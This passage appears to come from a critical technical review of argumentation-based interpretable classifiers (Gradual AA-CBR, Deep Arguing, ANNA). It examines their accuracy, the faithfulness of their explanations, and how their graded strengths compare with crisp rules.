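Gradual AA-CBR ran out of memory on five of the six tables, according to the appendix, although the results list these failures as timeouts. The method uses every training example as a case, so 30,000 examples need a matrix with 900 million entries. It ran on the sixth table, Glioma, but scored only 34.1, about what a classifier gets by giving every patient the same label.

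The earlier paper reported 0.86 for the same system on Glioma. The two figures differ partly because 0.86 was a best result and 34.1 is an average over five runs. If only 11% of starts succeed, all five will fail more than half the time. The new experiment also used a larger feature extractor. Deep Arguing's average of 82.3 is below the older system's best score, so its advantage on this dataset is mainly that it trains reliably.

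### A ship among trucks

Gould and Toni illustrate the explanations with a CIFAR-10 photograph that Deep Arguing classifies as a ship. The full graph covers ten classes, so they show only the ships and trucks, and only arrows whose weights exceed 0.25 in absolute value.

The new image attacks all but one of the trucks as irrelevant, but only one of the ships, which was photographed from above. No truck attacks a ship. The target argument for "ship" therefore ends up stronger than the one for "truck". In each class, two cases attack the target arguments strongly. These are the least exceptional cases of their class, which Gould and Toni take to mean the most typical. The rule about cases in between weakens the attacks from the others.

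A user can compare any two classes this way, for example by asking why the image is a ship rather than a truck. They can also check the remark about the ship seen from above by looking at the image.

But the order of the cases is strange if, as Gould and Toni conclude from the missing attacks, ships are more exceptional than trucks. The new image is more exceptional than most of the ships, yet most of the trucks are irrelevant to it. A majority vote among 64 numbers allows this, but AA-CBR does not, because a new case that contains a past case also contains everything inside that past case.

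### Are the explanations faithful?

Gould and Toni call the explanations faithful, and in one sense they are, because the full graph determines the label. Anyone with all the starting strengths and weights could repeat the updates by hand and get the same prediction. A graph that only imitates a trained network may give a different prediction from the network.

The weights come from a deep network that nobody can interpret. The model classified the photograph as a ship largely because the network rated nearly all the trucks irrelevant, and the graph doesn't contain the reason for that rating. ANNA's disputes can identify the feature that makes a past case irrelevant, whereas in Deep Arguing the explanation is that the new image was not far enough ahead on 64 unnamed numbers.

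The network could even determine the prediction by itself, by learning to rate the cases of every wrong class as irrelevant. The graph would then only count the remaining cases, and the attacks between cases would not affect the result. Gould and Toni try to prevent such shortcuts by using one function for both exceptions and irrelevance, which makes them harder to learn but not impossible. A simple test, which the paper does not include, would be to delete all attacks between past cases, keep those on the target arguments, and measure how far the accuracy falls.

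The displayed graph is less faithful than the full one. Ten hidden attacks of weight −0.2, each from an argument of strength 1, together lower a target argument by 2, more than any single visible attack can. The eight hidden classes can also attack both ships and trucks. Showing everything would hardly help, because with 50 cases and ten target arguments, the full graph can contain more than 1,700 arrows, not counting those added by the new image. There is also no test with users.

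Training can also change what the strengths mean. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence of this from a different task, checking factual claims. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim, a scoring model gives each argument a starting strength, and a fixed formula combines these strengths into a verdict of true, false or uncertain. The researchers trained the scoring model by passing errors back through the formula, and checked whether its scores put four arguments of decreasing quality, written by GPT-5, in the intended order.

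| Source of the starting strengths | Accuracy, 750 claims | Balanced accuracy, 1,746 real-world claims | Agreement with intended order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no training | 0.585 | 0.406 | 0.878 |
| Trained for correct verdicts | 0.677 | 0.460 | 0.709 |
| Also trained for order and consistency | 0.584 | 0.466 | 0.921 |

Training for correct verdicts improved the verdicts but made the scores less sensible as measures of an argument's quality. Adding losses for order and consistency repaired the scores, but it erased all the improvement in verdicts on the first set of claims, though none of it on the second. Freedman and colleagues call their explanations faithful by construction. This is true in that the scores determine the verdict, but a reader who takes a high score to mean a good argument may be wrong. Deep Arguing has no comparable check on whether its starting strengths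 mean anything, and in the ship example they were all 1.

### Crisp rules or trainable strengths

ANNA's rules make it easier to know what to contest in a prediction than Deep Arguing's numerical strengths do. In ANNA, a single unanswered exception decides the prediction, so a person can contest it by disputing that exception. With numerical strengths, a class can win by 0.62 to 0.58 after dozens of small contributions, and there may be no single argument whose removal would change the result.

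Numerical values make training possible. They also let other cases outweigh a badly labelled one, which could decide a prediction by itself in AA-CBR. Gould and Toni suggest that users can judge how far to trust a prediction from the strengths in Gradual AA-CBR. This would require strong predictions to be right more often than weak ones, which nobody has tested.

Neither Gradual AA-CBR nor Deep Arguing comes with an equivalent set of logical rules. ANNA's theorem and the matching rules of De Angelis and colleagues both require every argument to be either accepted or rejected. With graded strengths, an argument might start at 0.5 and have two attackers that each subtract 0.3. Either attacker alone would leave it at 0.2, and both together would reduce it to 0. A rule with "not" in front of each attacker would reject the argument as soon as one of them was accepted.

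We could still write numerical rules for Deep Arguing. As long as the same set of arguments has strengths above 0, each update only multiplies and adds, so each set gives one formula for the final strengths. But 50 cases allow up to 2⁵⁰ sets, and the formulas would contain degrees of irrelevance that only the network can compute, rather than wheels, water or anything else in the picture.

Gradual AA-CBR is equivalent to its weighted sum and the ranges that go with each class. This much simpler form resembles the five-line scoring system for mushrooms and is easier to read than a graph of hundreds of cases, but it contains no arguments.

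One might be able to recover crisp rules from a trained Deep Arguing model by rounding every weight between cases to 0 or −1, dropping the supports, and then extracting rules as ANNA does. The rules would only approximate the model, so one would need to measure how well they agree with it. The network would still have to determine which cases are relevant. Gould and Toni don't try this in either of their papers.
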